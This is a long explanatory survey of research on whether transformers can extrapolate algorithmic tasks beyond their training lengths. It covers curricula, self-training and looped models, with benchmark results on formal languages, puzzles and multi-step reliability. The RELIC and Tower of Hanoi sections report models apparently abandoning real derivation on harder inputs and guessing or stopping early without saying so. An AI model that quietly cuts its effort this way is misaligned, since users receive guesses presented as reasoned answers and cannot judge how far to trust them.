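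Removing the steps gradually works better. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained a model to write out full working for multiplication, then deleted a few tokens from the start of the working and trained it again, repeating this until only the answer remained. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers without written steps, with up to 99% accuracy. With ordinary training, it could not get past four digits. Each model multiplied numbers of the length it had trained on, so the result does not show generalization to longer numbers.

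*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), by Xiaoyan Bai, Itamar Pres and colleagues, investigated why ordinary training fails. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on four products of digits and a carry from the columns to the right, so the network has to combine information from many positions. A model trained on written steps that were gradually removed had learned to compute these products at earlier positions and retrieve them later. Ordinary training converged on a solution without these long-range connections. When the model was also trained to predict the running sum internally, it learned to multiply without seeing written steps.

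Multiplication is in TC0, so fixed depth is not an obstacle, and better training could make the written steps unnecessary. If composing permutations in S5 is outside TC0, training a transformer to do it without written steps cannot succeed at every length, however gradually training removes them.

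## Do pretraining, scale and further training remove the limits?

Pretraining makes transformers much better at some formal tasks, but it does not seem to change which tasks they can learn to extrapolate. Making models larger has not helped much either. Models do solve longer problems if they train on their own answers to slightly longer ones, or if they can run their layers more times on longer inputs.

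### What pretraining changes

Most of the experiments so far used small networks trained only on the task. A language model might do better because it has more layers and has been trained on ordinary text, which involves a lot of copying and looking things up. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten retrieval and copying tasks.

In the six retrieval tasks, the model reads a string and then a query symbol, and has to give the symbol just before or just after the query symbol in the string. If the string is k 7 m 4 and the query is 7, the symbol before it is k and the symbol after it is m. If the query symbol occurs several times, the task specifies whether to use the first or the last occurrence. In the other four tasks, the model copies a string forwards or backwards, with or without repeated symbols.

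Extended C-RASP has programs for six of the ten tasks, and the direction does not affect whether a program exists. Retrieval from the last occurrence has no program because it is a form of the flip-flop task.

| Task | C-RASP program? | Pretrained models, up to 50 symbols | Fine-tuned GPT-2, twice the training length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve next to the only occurrence | Yes | Fairly good to the right, worse to the left | Perfect |
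| Retrieve next to the first occurrence | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
| Retrieve next to the last occurrence | No | Poor | Accuracy fell |
| Copy without repeats | Yes | Good forwards, worse backwards | Perfect |
| Copy with repeats | No | Nearly perfect forwards, worse backwards | Accuracy fell |

The pretrained models were Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, working from examples in the prompt. Their results don't match the theory. They copied strings with repeats almost perfectly, although no program exists for that task, and did badly at retrieval from the first occurrence, which does have a program. Every model was also better at going right than left, for every prompt and length.

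The difference between forward and backward copying comes from attention heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it, which is useful for predicting ordinary text. An anti-induction head instead copies the token before that earlier occurrence, which is useful much less often. When Veitsman and colleagues disabled the induction heads, forward copying collapsed and backward copying hardly changed. When they disabled the anti-induction heads, backward copying collapsed and forward copying hardly changed.

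Strings of 50 symbols are short for a language model, so the experimenters also tested copying on randomized "Lorem ipsum" paragraphs of about 500 tokens. The models made occasional errors. Nearly all of these began just after a token that appeared more than once with different tokens following it, where an induction head can continue from the wrong occurrence. The same models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly, perhaps because the meaning of the text helped them track their position in it.

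Fine-tuning gives a cleaner test because the experimenter controls the training lengths. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 symbols and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. The difference between left and right largely disappeared, and accuracy matched the theory's predictions on every task. Fine-tuning could develop skills that pretraining had left undeveloped if a C-RASP program existed for the task, but the model still failed to extrapolate reliably on tasks without one.

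This is one model with an old design, and the results include only training runs that fitted the training data. The experimenters also acknowledge they do not know what lengths the larger models saw in pretraining. If those lengths cover everything a user is likely to ask for, extrapolation may not matter much in practice.

In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to track items in five boxes through up to 16 moves, then tested them on 256 moves. When answering in a single pass, models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters averaged 22%, 21% and 18% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that length generalization does not follow the usual scaling laws, and that more parameters and data do not necessarily help.

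### Learning from its own answers

A model that is accurate slightly beyond its training lengths can produce training data for those lengths. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, used this to extend a standard transformer with 14 million parameters. For addition with reversed digits, the procedure was:

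1. Train the model on 2 million correctly answered sums of up to 16 digits.
2. Have the model answer 50,000 sums of 17 digits.
3. Train it further on the original sums and its own answers, drawing half of the examples from the newest batch.
4. Repeat with 18 digits, then 19, and so on.

On harder tasks, they also discarded suspicious answers before each round of training. A length filter removed answers much shorter than the longest in the batch, because the models often left out digits or steps when they made errors. A voting filter kept an answer only if most or all of several separately trained models agreed on it.

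| Task | Length of the correct examples | Length reached | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits reversed | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying digits | 10 digits | 120 digits | None |
| Addition, usual order | 10 digits | 70 digits | Length |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits | Length and voting |
| Shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | Voting |

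The method works only while errors in the new answers stay rare. Training on wrong answers to 17-digit sums makes the model worse at 18-digit sums, which adds more wrong answers to the next batch, until accuracy collapses. Without a filter, accuracy on multiplying two six-digit numbers was 13.7% after seven rounds. Voting helped because the models made different mistakes. Five models averaged 31% accuracy on products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, but 93.3% of the answers that at least four of them agreed on were correct.

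The models also memorized their mistakes, and their accuracy on sums they had answered wrongly fell further in later rounds. Memorizing mistakes did not always harm their performance on new sums. When the experimenters deliberately added errors, models tolerated more of them after 20 rounds than after five. Dropped digits and slightly wrong digits did more damage than random answers, probably because the first two form a pattern that a model can learn.

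Progress can also speed up, because a model tends to extrapolate further beyond its training lengths with each round. By adding several lengths at once, Lee and colleagues reached 10 × 10 multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. However, they chose the lengths by checking accuracy against the true answers, which a developer without those answers could not do. Pretrained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters improved faster than the small model on reversed addition, so pretraining can make this method more efficient.

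These results are compatible with the limits on extrapolation. Any string of more than ten digits contains a repeat, so no C-RASP program can copy long strings of digits. The model did learn to copy 120 digits, but by then it had trained on strings of about 110. The developer has to supply longer problems and rank them by difficulty, which is easy for sums and much harder for most practical work.

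### How structure affects a chain of thought

The number of rounds needed depends on how far a model extrapolates after each one. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some state-tracking tasks, how far a model extrapolates depends on the algebraic structure of the moves. Each problem is a list of lines such as "b = move 3 applied to a", followed by a starting value for the first variable. The model writes the value of each variable in turn. To write the next value, it has to find the latest value and the line that applies a move to it.

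The first kind of structure is like a dial with six positions, where each move turns the dial by a fixed number of places. Only a turn of three places takes the dial from position 2 to position 5. Mathematicians call such a system simply transitive, meaning that exactly one move connects any two states.

The second kind is like following one cup while someone shuffles five. Of the 120 possible shuffles, 24 (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) take the cup from place 2 to place 5, since the other four cups can end up in any order.

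With the dial, training on chains of one and two moves focuses the model's attention sharply on the right lines. With the cups, a model can attend partly to the wrong shuffle and still get the right answer, so training can end with less focused attention. This lack of focus matters more on longer problems, because each extra irrelevant line draws a little more attention away from the right ones.

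The chance of a harmless mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because it is similar in both tasks. A random shuffle moves the cup to the right place one time in five, and a random turn of a six-position dial is right one time in six. The proof also relies on a second difference. A trained network handles each combination of position and turn separately, but it groups together all 24 shuffles that have the same effect on the cup. This makes it harder to balance attention between the current value and the next move.

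The proof guarantees success on the dial problem for chains whose length grows as a power of the vocabulary size, but on the cups problem only for chains up to a constant multiple of the training length. However, a model that can handle twice its training length can label those longer problems, train on them and double again. Yu Huang and colleagues proved that repeating this eventually lets the model solve the longest chains that the vocabulary has enough variable names to write.

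When one-layer transformers were trained on five moves, the dial model was nearly perfect up to 160 moves, while the cup model did much worse beyond its training length. After further training on its own answers at lengths of 10, 20 and 40, the cup model matched the dial model up to 160. This result is stronger than that of the copying experiment because 160 is four times the longest chain in the final round of training.

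The proof covers a simplified network that first learns to apply moves and then learns to find the right lines. Every variable also has a unique name, so the model never has to find a line by its position. Like the signpost tokens of Kraus and colleagues, these names remove one of the main difficulties of long chains.

### Reusing layers on longer inputs

The limits on a single pass apply to transformers with a fixed number of layers. A looped transformer instead runs the same block of layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a network can compute parity by combining one more bit with the running answer in each repetition. It needs four repetitions for 1101 and 100 for a 100-bit string.

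During training, the network repeated a block of layers once for each input bit and learned only from final answers. It had to produce the correct answer for a three-bit string after three repetitions and for a four-bit string after four, which encourages the block to do one useful step each time. After training on strings of up to about 20 bits, the network was nearly perfect on strings of more than 40. An ordinary transformer with 20 times as many layers as the block generalized less well.

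This training method requires knowing how many steps each problem takes. At test time, the network can stop at the repetition where it is most confident. That worked well for tasks such as addition, where the answer stayed stable once found, but less well for parity when the network had to choose when to stop for each string separately.

Looped transformers still fail on inputs much longer than those they were trained on. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied small looped models that followed chains of relations between entities. One model trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right when the input had 30 tokens. The researchers then replaced its internal record of the current entity with the one it formed when given only the first 20 tokens, and accuracy on the same steps rose to 83.6%. The model could still apply the rule, but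 the longer input had degraded the record it applied the rule to. The model also had little ability to recover from an error.

Wang and colleagues reduced this kind of drift in October 2026. They took a pretrained 24-layer Qwen2.5 model and made it repeat the middle eight layers. They trained it to predict the state after one move in the first repetition, after two moves in the second, and so on. They also rescaled the internal vectors after each repetition to keep their size constant. The table gives percent accuracy for versions of the same model trained on up to 16 moves of items between five boxes.

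| Model | 32 moves | 64 moves | 128 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, 24 layers | 19 | 20 | 17 |
| Single pass, 48 layers | 39 | 14 | Not reported |
| Written steps | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Repeated layers, random number of repetitions in training | 55 | 20 | 25 |
| Repeated layers, one move per repetition | 100 | 100 | 99.3 |

Guessing gives 20%, so doubling the number of layers helped only a little, and repetition alone was not enough either. A stricter test required the model to get all five boxes right. After training on up to 32 moves, the new method averaged 95.5% at 512 moves. The model that wrote out its steps was perfect at training lengths but scored 0.8% at both 256 and 512 moves, about the same as guessing among the 120 possible arrangements. It used one format for its steps, and other formats might extrapolate better.

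Looped models also need a way to stop at the right point, because the best ones gave wrong answers soon after running past the end of the problem. Wang and colleagues trained the model to signal when it had finished, which worked almost as well as giving it the number of moves. Results with larger models were less consistent. On 256 moves, the best of three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model scored 100%, but the average was 81%.

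### Three ways a limit can seem to disappear

When a model succeeds on a task that earlier models failed, it may have learned the rule and so also succeed on inputs longer than any in training. Alternatively, its training data may now include inputs as long as those in the test, or it may work through written steps instead of computing the answer in a single pass. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by varying input length and whether the model may write before it answers.

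| Explanation | Answering immediately | Far beyond the training lengths |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned the rule in a single pass | Still accurate | Still accurate |
| The training range has grown | Still accurate up to about the longest training inputs | Accuracy falls |
| The computation has moved into written steps | Accuracy falls on long inputs | Depends on how well the written procedure extrapolates |

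Lee and colleagues added longer strings to the training data, so the growing training range is the best explanation for their copying results. One can test this explanation by training several models with the same architecture on the same task, each up to a different length. If models trained on longer strings stay accurate up to longer lengths but still fail beyond them, the limit is still there.

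Experimenters can test whether a model needs its written steps by forbidding them or by erasing them as the model writes. When He and colleagues erased them, accuracy on their five-object task fell to chance. Even if the steps are essential, experimenters still have to test them on longer problems. Written steps extrapolated very well in the dial model but not in the boxes experiment.

Success far beyond the training lengths is strong evidence that a model has learned something general, but what it learned may not be the intended step-by-step rule. In one task from *Beyond the Training Horizon*, each step multiplies a number by a given value, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. If the divisor is 50, multiplying by 10 in one step and by 5 in the next leaves 6, whatever the starting value. A model can therefore ignore everything before those two steps. Liang and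 colleagues found that models extrapolated more often when the task allowed such shortcuts, and that many of the correct intermediate values were hard to find inside those models. To rule out these shortcuts, a test should use steps that never erase earlier information, such as shuffles.

These tests are hard to apply to commercial language models, because outsiders do not know what lengths the training data covered and may not be able to turn off hidden reasoning. An experimenter can invent a rule unlikely to appear in the training data, but the model may still have practised similar rules at the same lengths. Fine-tuning an open model on a new task with a known maximum length gives a clearer answer, but only for that model.

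## How do large language models perform on formal tasks?

Large language models from 2025 and early 2026 could usually state the rules of a formal task and apply them to small cases, but most made mistakes once a task took more than a few dozen steps. Researchers put the rules in the prompt and usually let the model reason in writing before it answers, so the scores mostly reflect performance with written reasoning, not in a single forward pass. The scores also go out of date quickly. Most are for models from 2025, the newest are for models from spring 2026, and companies have released stronger models since.

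### Tasks from every level of the hierarchy

In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on ChomskyBench, a set of 115 tasks from all four levels of the Chomsky hierarchy. One task gives the rules of a machine that recognizes even-length palindromes. The model must trace the machine on the string abba and report the number of steps, the final state, and the counts of two kinds of marks the machine leaves on its tape. An answer counts only if every part is right, and models generally had one attempt per task.

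ChomskyBench splits the context-free level into deterministic and nondeterministic languages. A deterministic machine with a stack never has a choice of moves, and it can check a string like aaabbb. Recognizing palindromes takes a nondeterministic machine because it has to guess where the middle is. The table gives percent accuracy for five of the models and the average for all 12.

| Model | Regular | Context-free, deterministic | Context-free, nondeterministic | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable | Overall |
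|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | 33.3 | 20.7 | 28.6 | 25.0 | 21.7 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 41.7 | 20.7 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 33.3 | 20.7 | 23.8 | 7.1 | 13.0 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 25.0 | 6.9 | 19.0 | 21.4 | 21.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 12.5 | 17.2 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 9.6 |
| Average of 12 models | 22.4 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 15.3 |

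OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 27.8%. This is low partly because the scoring was strict, as o3 got a little over half of the individual parts right. The overall scores are probably slightly too high, because Dong and colleagues seem to have divided by the official total of 115. The five scores for o3 correspond to 32 correct answers out of 125, or 25.6%.

Scores follow the Chomsky hierarchy only loosely, although the paper describes performance as "strictly stratified" by it. Only one of the 12 models, Qwen3-235B, does worse at each successive level, and merging the two context-free categories raises the number to three. GPT-5 scored about three times as high on recursively enumerable tasks as on deterministic context-free ones. On average, models did best on regular languages and somewhat worse on the top two levels than on the context-free tasks.

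Many of the differences could be due to chance. The scores are consistent with 21 to 29 tasks per level, so one answer changes a score by three to five percentage points. A model that can solve a quarter of such tasks would typically score up to nine points above or below 25% by chance.

The hierarchy is also unlikely to rank these tasks strictly, because it concerns strings of every length, while the palindrome task involves one machine and one four-letter string. To answer correctly, the model has to carry out a number of steps without a mistake. Dong and colleagues argue that the level matters more than input length, because input lengths overlap across levels. But a Turing machine can take far more steps than a finite automaton on an input of the same length, so the effect of the level may be partly due to the number of steps.

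Some wrong answers may come from unclear questions. The palindrome machine has two rules for the same state and symbol, and only the comments beside them suggest when to use each. The number of steps depends on that choice, so a model could track every step correctly and still get no credit for the task.

### What repeated attempts add

Dong and colleagues collected 32 answers to every task from one model, DeepSeek V3.1 from August 2025. A single answer was right 12.5% of the time, but at least one of the 32 was right on 39.1% of the tasks. Each doubling of the number of answers added about five percentage points. They extend this trend to estimate that reaching 90% would take more than 10,000 answers per task, though nobody knows whether the trend would hold that far.

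To benefit from the extra answers, a user must pick out the right one. Taking the most common of the 32 answers gave only 17.4%. A perfect checker would give the full 39.1%, but for a task like tracing a machine, a program that can check the answer can usually compute it too. Dong and colleagues' programs for these tasks ran in under a millisecond, while o3 averaged 21 to 77 seconds, depending on the level.

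The gains did not follow the hierarchy either. With 32 attempts and a perfect checker, accuracy rose from 21.9% to 64.7% on nondeterministic context-free tasks, but only from 5.8% to 13.6% on regular ones. Switching on the model's reasoning mode raised accuracy on regular tasks to 20.8% and lowered it on context-sensitive tasks to 3.6% (one task out of 28), while the overall score hardly changed.

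### Recognizing strings from a grammar in the prompt

Varying only the size of a problem makes it easier to see where models start to fail. For the *RELIC* benchmark, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated 200 random context-free grammars and asked models whether a given grammar could produce a given string.

A grammar is a list of replacement rules. Suppose the rules allow S to become AB, A to become either CA or x, B to become z, and C to become y. The grammar can produce yyxz, because S becomes AB, A becomes CA and then CCA, and the remaining letters become y, y, x and z. A model has to find such a derivation or establish that none exists. This is easy with five rules, but the largest grammars in RELIC had nearly 500 rules that replace one symbol with two, as S becomes AB here, and the strings had up to 50 symbols.

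Petty and colleagues tested eight models, including five from OpenAI that they ran in April and May 2025. The best, o3, was right 70.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The smaller reasoning model o4-mini reached 59.2%, and GPT-4.1 reached 53.9%. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings. Accuracy began to drop steeply at string lengths between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model, and every model was close to chance on the largest grammars. The strings outside the language were fairly easy to reject because they were random sequences rather than near misses like those in FLaRe.

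Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the written reasoning of three GPT-4.1 models into attempts to apply the grammar's rules and guesses based on superficial features. The models often tried to derive short strings, but they increasingly guessed as the strings got longer. One model rejected a string for lacking a symbol that did not appear in the grammar. The amount of reasoning peaked at around 10% of the permitted length and then shrank for longer strings, although a correct method needs more work for them.

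The number of tokens that o3 and o4-mini used rose and fell in the same way. Petty and colleagues infer that these models also switched to guessing, which they call "quiet quitting". This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because OpenAI hides the models' reasoning.

They also believe that the models could succeed on hard cases with better strategies, which is less certain. A standard parsing method considers every way to split every substring in two. A string of 50 symbols has 20,825 such splits, and testing each against 500 rules takes more than ten million checks. A clever search can skip most of them, but a model may still have too little room to finish. Guessing is then reasonable, but a user who sees only the final "yes" or "no" cannot tell a guess from a derivation.

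### The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a similar drop in effort in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), which used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The paper started a public dispute about what such failures mean.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255, and ten need 1,023.

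In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping two groups of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all from early 2025. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to almost zero on slightly larger puzzles. Around the same point, they began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Claude failed much sooner on River Crossing. With three pairs, the solution takes 11 crossings, but Claude's moves were valid only up to about the fourth.

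Shojaee and colleagues then put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same number of disks. Critics suggested that the models had already learned this famous algorithm, so supplying it added no information. Shojaee and colleagues responded by repeating the test on the less familiar checkers puzzle, where supplying an algorithm did not help either. They conclude that the models have trouble carrying out exact steps, and they go further and suggest "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The algorithm test supports the first conclusion better than the second, since small errors can add up over a long solution even when a model has the right method.

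### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, by Lawsen (2025), who credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its strongest point is that the original experiments gave models a score of zero on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a later version of their paper, but replied that the models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

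Lawsen also argued that the models hit their output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks takes 82,000, while the models could write at most 64,000. The limit rules out the largest puzzles, which Shojaee and colleagues also removed, but it cannot explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves takes about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen conceded this and suggested that the models stopped early rather than being cut off, citing an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long.

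Shojaee and colleagues report that the first illegal move in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle came after around 40 of the 255 moves. A decision to stop could explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an error this early. To test whether random token sampling caused the errors, they had DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token. It then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% with sampling.

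Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always wrote a correct one. This shows that the models knew the algorithm, but not that they could write out all 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools to measure the models' own reasoning. Someone forecasting what an AI system will achieve in practice may care more about the program, because a system that can run it will solve the puzzle at any practical size.

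### A replication in Spain

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the argument about output length directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the Tower of Hanoi in short stages, where the model wrote only a few moves at a time and each new prompt started from the position it had reached. With ten attempts at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at four disks and often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

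This confirms that long outputs were not the only problem, but splitting the puzzle into stages may have added a new one. A model that starts in the middle of a puzzle first has to work out how far the procedure has got, which it would not need to do if it were writing the whole solution.

The results for River Crossing were very different from Apple's. When the puzzles had solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved even the largest, in which 100 pairs crossed in a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with puzzles that had four or five pairs and a boat that held three. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues therefore argue that a puzzle's structure affects performance more than its size does, and dispute the idea that models simply break down as puzzles get bigger.

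The large puzzle is so easy because the boat holds four people. One pair can ferry all the others across, one pair at a time, so nobody is ever separated from their agent and every crossing is safe. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings, and each round differs only in which pair comes along. With a boat for three, pairs have to split up, and the solver has to search for a safe order. In the Tower of Hanoi, the procedure is known but the position of every disk matters. Move counts don't capture these differences in difficulty, so success over 197 crossings is weak evidence about whether a model can solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 255 moves.

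### Results from 2026

Later models went further on some of these puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. A model's result on one puzzle was a poor guide to its result on another. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, both from late 2025, solved the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level but did best on logical formulas, where it passed every level up to the sixth. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve a Rubik's Cube at the sixth level.

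Reasoning effort does not always drop, either. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on tasks with stacked blocks and that the number of reasoning tokens it used grew in proportion to the number of logical steps.

The newest models in these tests had to simulate Turing machines. Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, generated 116 machines that halt after 8 to 128 transitions. The prompt explained how to carry out a single transition in seven small steps. The model wrote out the new tape after each transition, and the run ended at the first mistake. The four models were GPT-5.4 (March 2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026), GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025).

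The share of runs without a mistake fell sharply after 20 transitions for every model. The oldest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did best, but fewer than a quarter of its runs were still correct from 60 transitions onward. Lima and colleagues describe this as getting a transition right about 25% of the time, which is misleading because the figure is the share of whole runs without a mistake. If mistakes were equally likely at each transition, the model would have been getting nearly 98% of transitions right.

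Some of these mistakes may have been copying errors. A transition changes only two or three symbols, but the model has to rewrite the whole tape, which could start with up to 64 symbols of just two kinds. Transformers have trouble copying long strings with many repeats, and the models did worse on longer tapes, although the number of transitions mattered more. They also did better when they could see their earlier work than when the prompt contained only the rules and the current tape, even though those two things fully determine the next transition.

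The models' ranking may partly reflect their settings. Lima and colleagues left the amount of reasoning at its default. When the models could see their earlier work, the two GPT models averaged about 6,000 tokens per run, compared with 37,000 for Gemini. The experiment therefore shows how the models performed as an ordinary API user would find them, and GPT-5.4 might have done much better with more reasoning.

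### Answers without written steps

Few measurements exist of what recent models can do without writing out intermediate steps. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt made models answer mathematics problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, got 45% right on a set of relatively easy competition problems. When the prompt also contained meaningless filler, such as the word "Filler" followed by a row of numbers, its score rose to 51%, a gain too large to be due to chance.

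Newer models perform better when given filler tokens, though models from before 2024 did not. This suggests that the newer models can use the extra positions to do more computation in parallel. But filler does not add layers, so a moderate amount of it does not remove the theoretical limit on what a model can compute in a single pass.

Competition problems are also short, so a model could score high on them and still fail to track a state through hundreds of changes. To measure that ability, an experimenter would have to gradually lengthen a single task without letting the model write out its work, as He and colleagues did with small models on their five-object task.

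## How does reliability change with the number of steps?

A model that gets 99% of steps right has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing a 100-step procedure without a mistake, assuming that every step is equally risky and that nobody corrects mistakes. In experiments, however, some models become less accurate as they go along, and some steps are much harder than others. Systems that check every step can also run for much longer than this formula predicts.

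### The compounding formula

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and a single error ruins the procedure. An n-step procedure then succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, this is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000.

The horizon length is the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls to a chosen level s. If p is the chance of getting each step right, solving pⁿ = s for n gives a horizon of ln(s)/ln(p). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula with s = 1/2, but someone who needs more reliability can choose a higher level.

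| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, the half-success horizon is about 0.69/(1 − p), so making a tenth as many errors allows ten times as many steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore give a false impression of slowing progress. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single steps, but it raises the horizon from 69 steps to 693. In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used the same assumptions to reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about language models.

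### Accuracy can fall along the way

To test whether step accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running sum. If the user names "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the sum is 88 after the first turn and 57 after the second.

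Seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce the same result, but the measured accuracy started higher and fell. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous answer, so mistakes carried over from earlier sums did not cause the fall. The models could also look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they had to do only one of the two.

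Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that long inputs cause some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a correct 100-turn history almost perfectly, but they too got worse when the history contained errors.

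Self-conditioning cannot shorten the horizon as defined above, because the horizon ends at the first error and the history is correct until then. It matters in tasks where a few errors are acceptable or the model can correct them, because one error makes others more likely.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to reach a correct result instead of continuing the existing pattern. Deleting the reasoning from earlier turns may also help. Prompting Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering accuracy, and prompting models to check their previous answers had mixed results. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped, but this works only if the task does not need older information.

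### How many steps fit into one answer?

Written reasoning also let models do much longer calculations within a single answer. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured how many they could sum with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120.

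If the compounding formula held, GPT-5's result would mean one error in about 9,750 steps and a 50% chance of completing about 6,800 steps without an error. However, adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so a transformer could in principle learn to do it without going through the list in order. A second test therefore used products of 2 × 2 matrices, which are probably outside TC0. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, which again helped substantially.

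These records are from 2025, and there seem to be no published running-sum results for the much stronger models of late 2026. Newer models still do worse on longer tasks of other kinds. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for simulated 3D worlds in which one event leads to the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. The model's score fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI.

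### Averages can mislead a forecaster

Forecasts extrapolated from short tasks can be far too pessimistic. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models arithmetic procedures with every step spelled out. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. If every step had the same chance of success, the 5-step result would imply about 91% accuracy per step, and only 0.015% of the 95-step answers would be correct.

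The gap exists partly because the average combines strong and weak models. Suppose one model gets 99.9% of steps right and another gets 90%. Their average accuracy at 5 steps is 79%, from which the formula predicts about 1% at 95 steps. Their true average at 95 steps is 45%, because the strong model still succeeds 91% of the time. Some failures also had little to do with the number of steps. At 5 steps, 29% of failures were responses with no answer in the required format.

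Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, but the share of first errors that came from using the wrong values or skipping a step rose with length, from 22.5% to 36.3%. Seven of the ten models that showed their steps got 12–20% of problems right despite a mistake along the way. Models almost never gave a wrong answer and then corrected it.

### Errors that build up before they show

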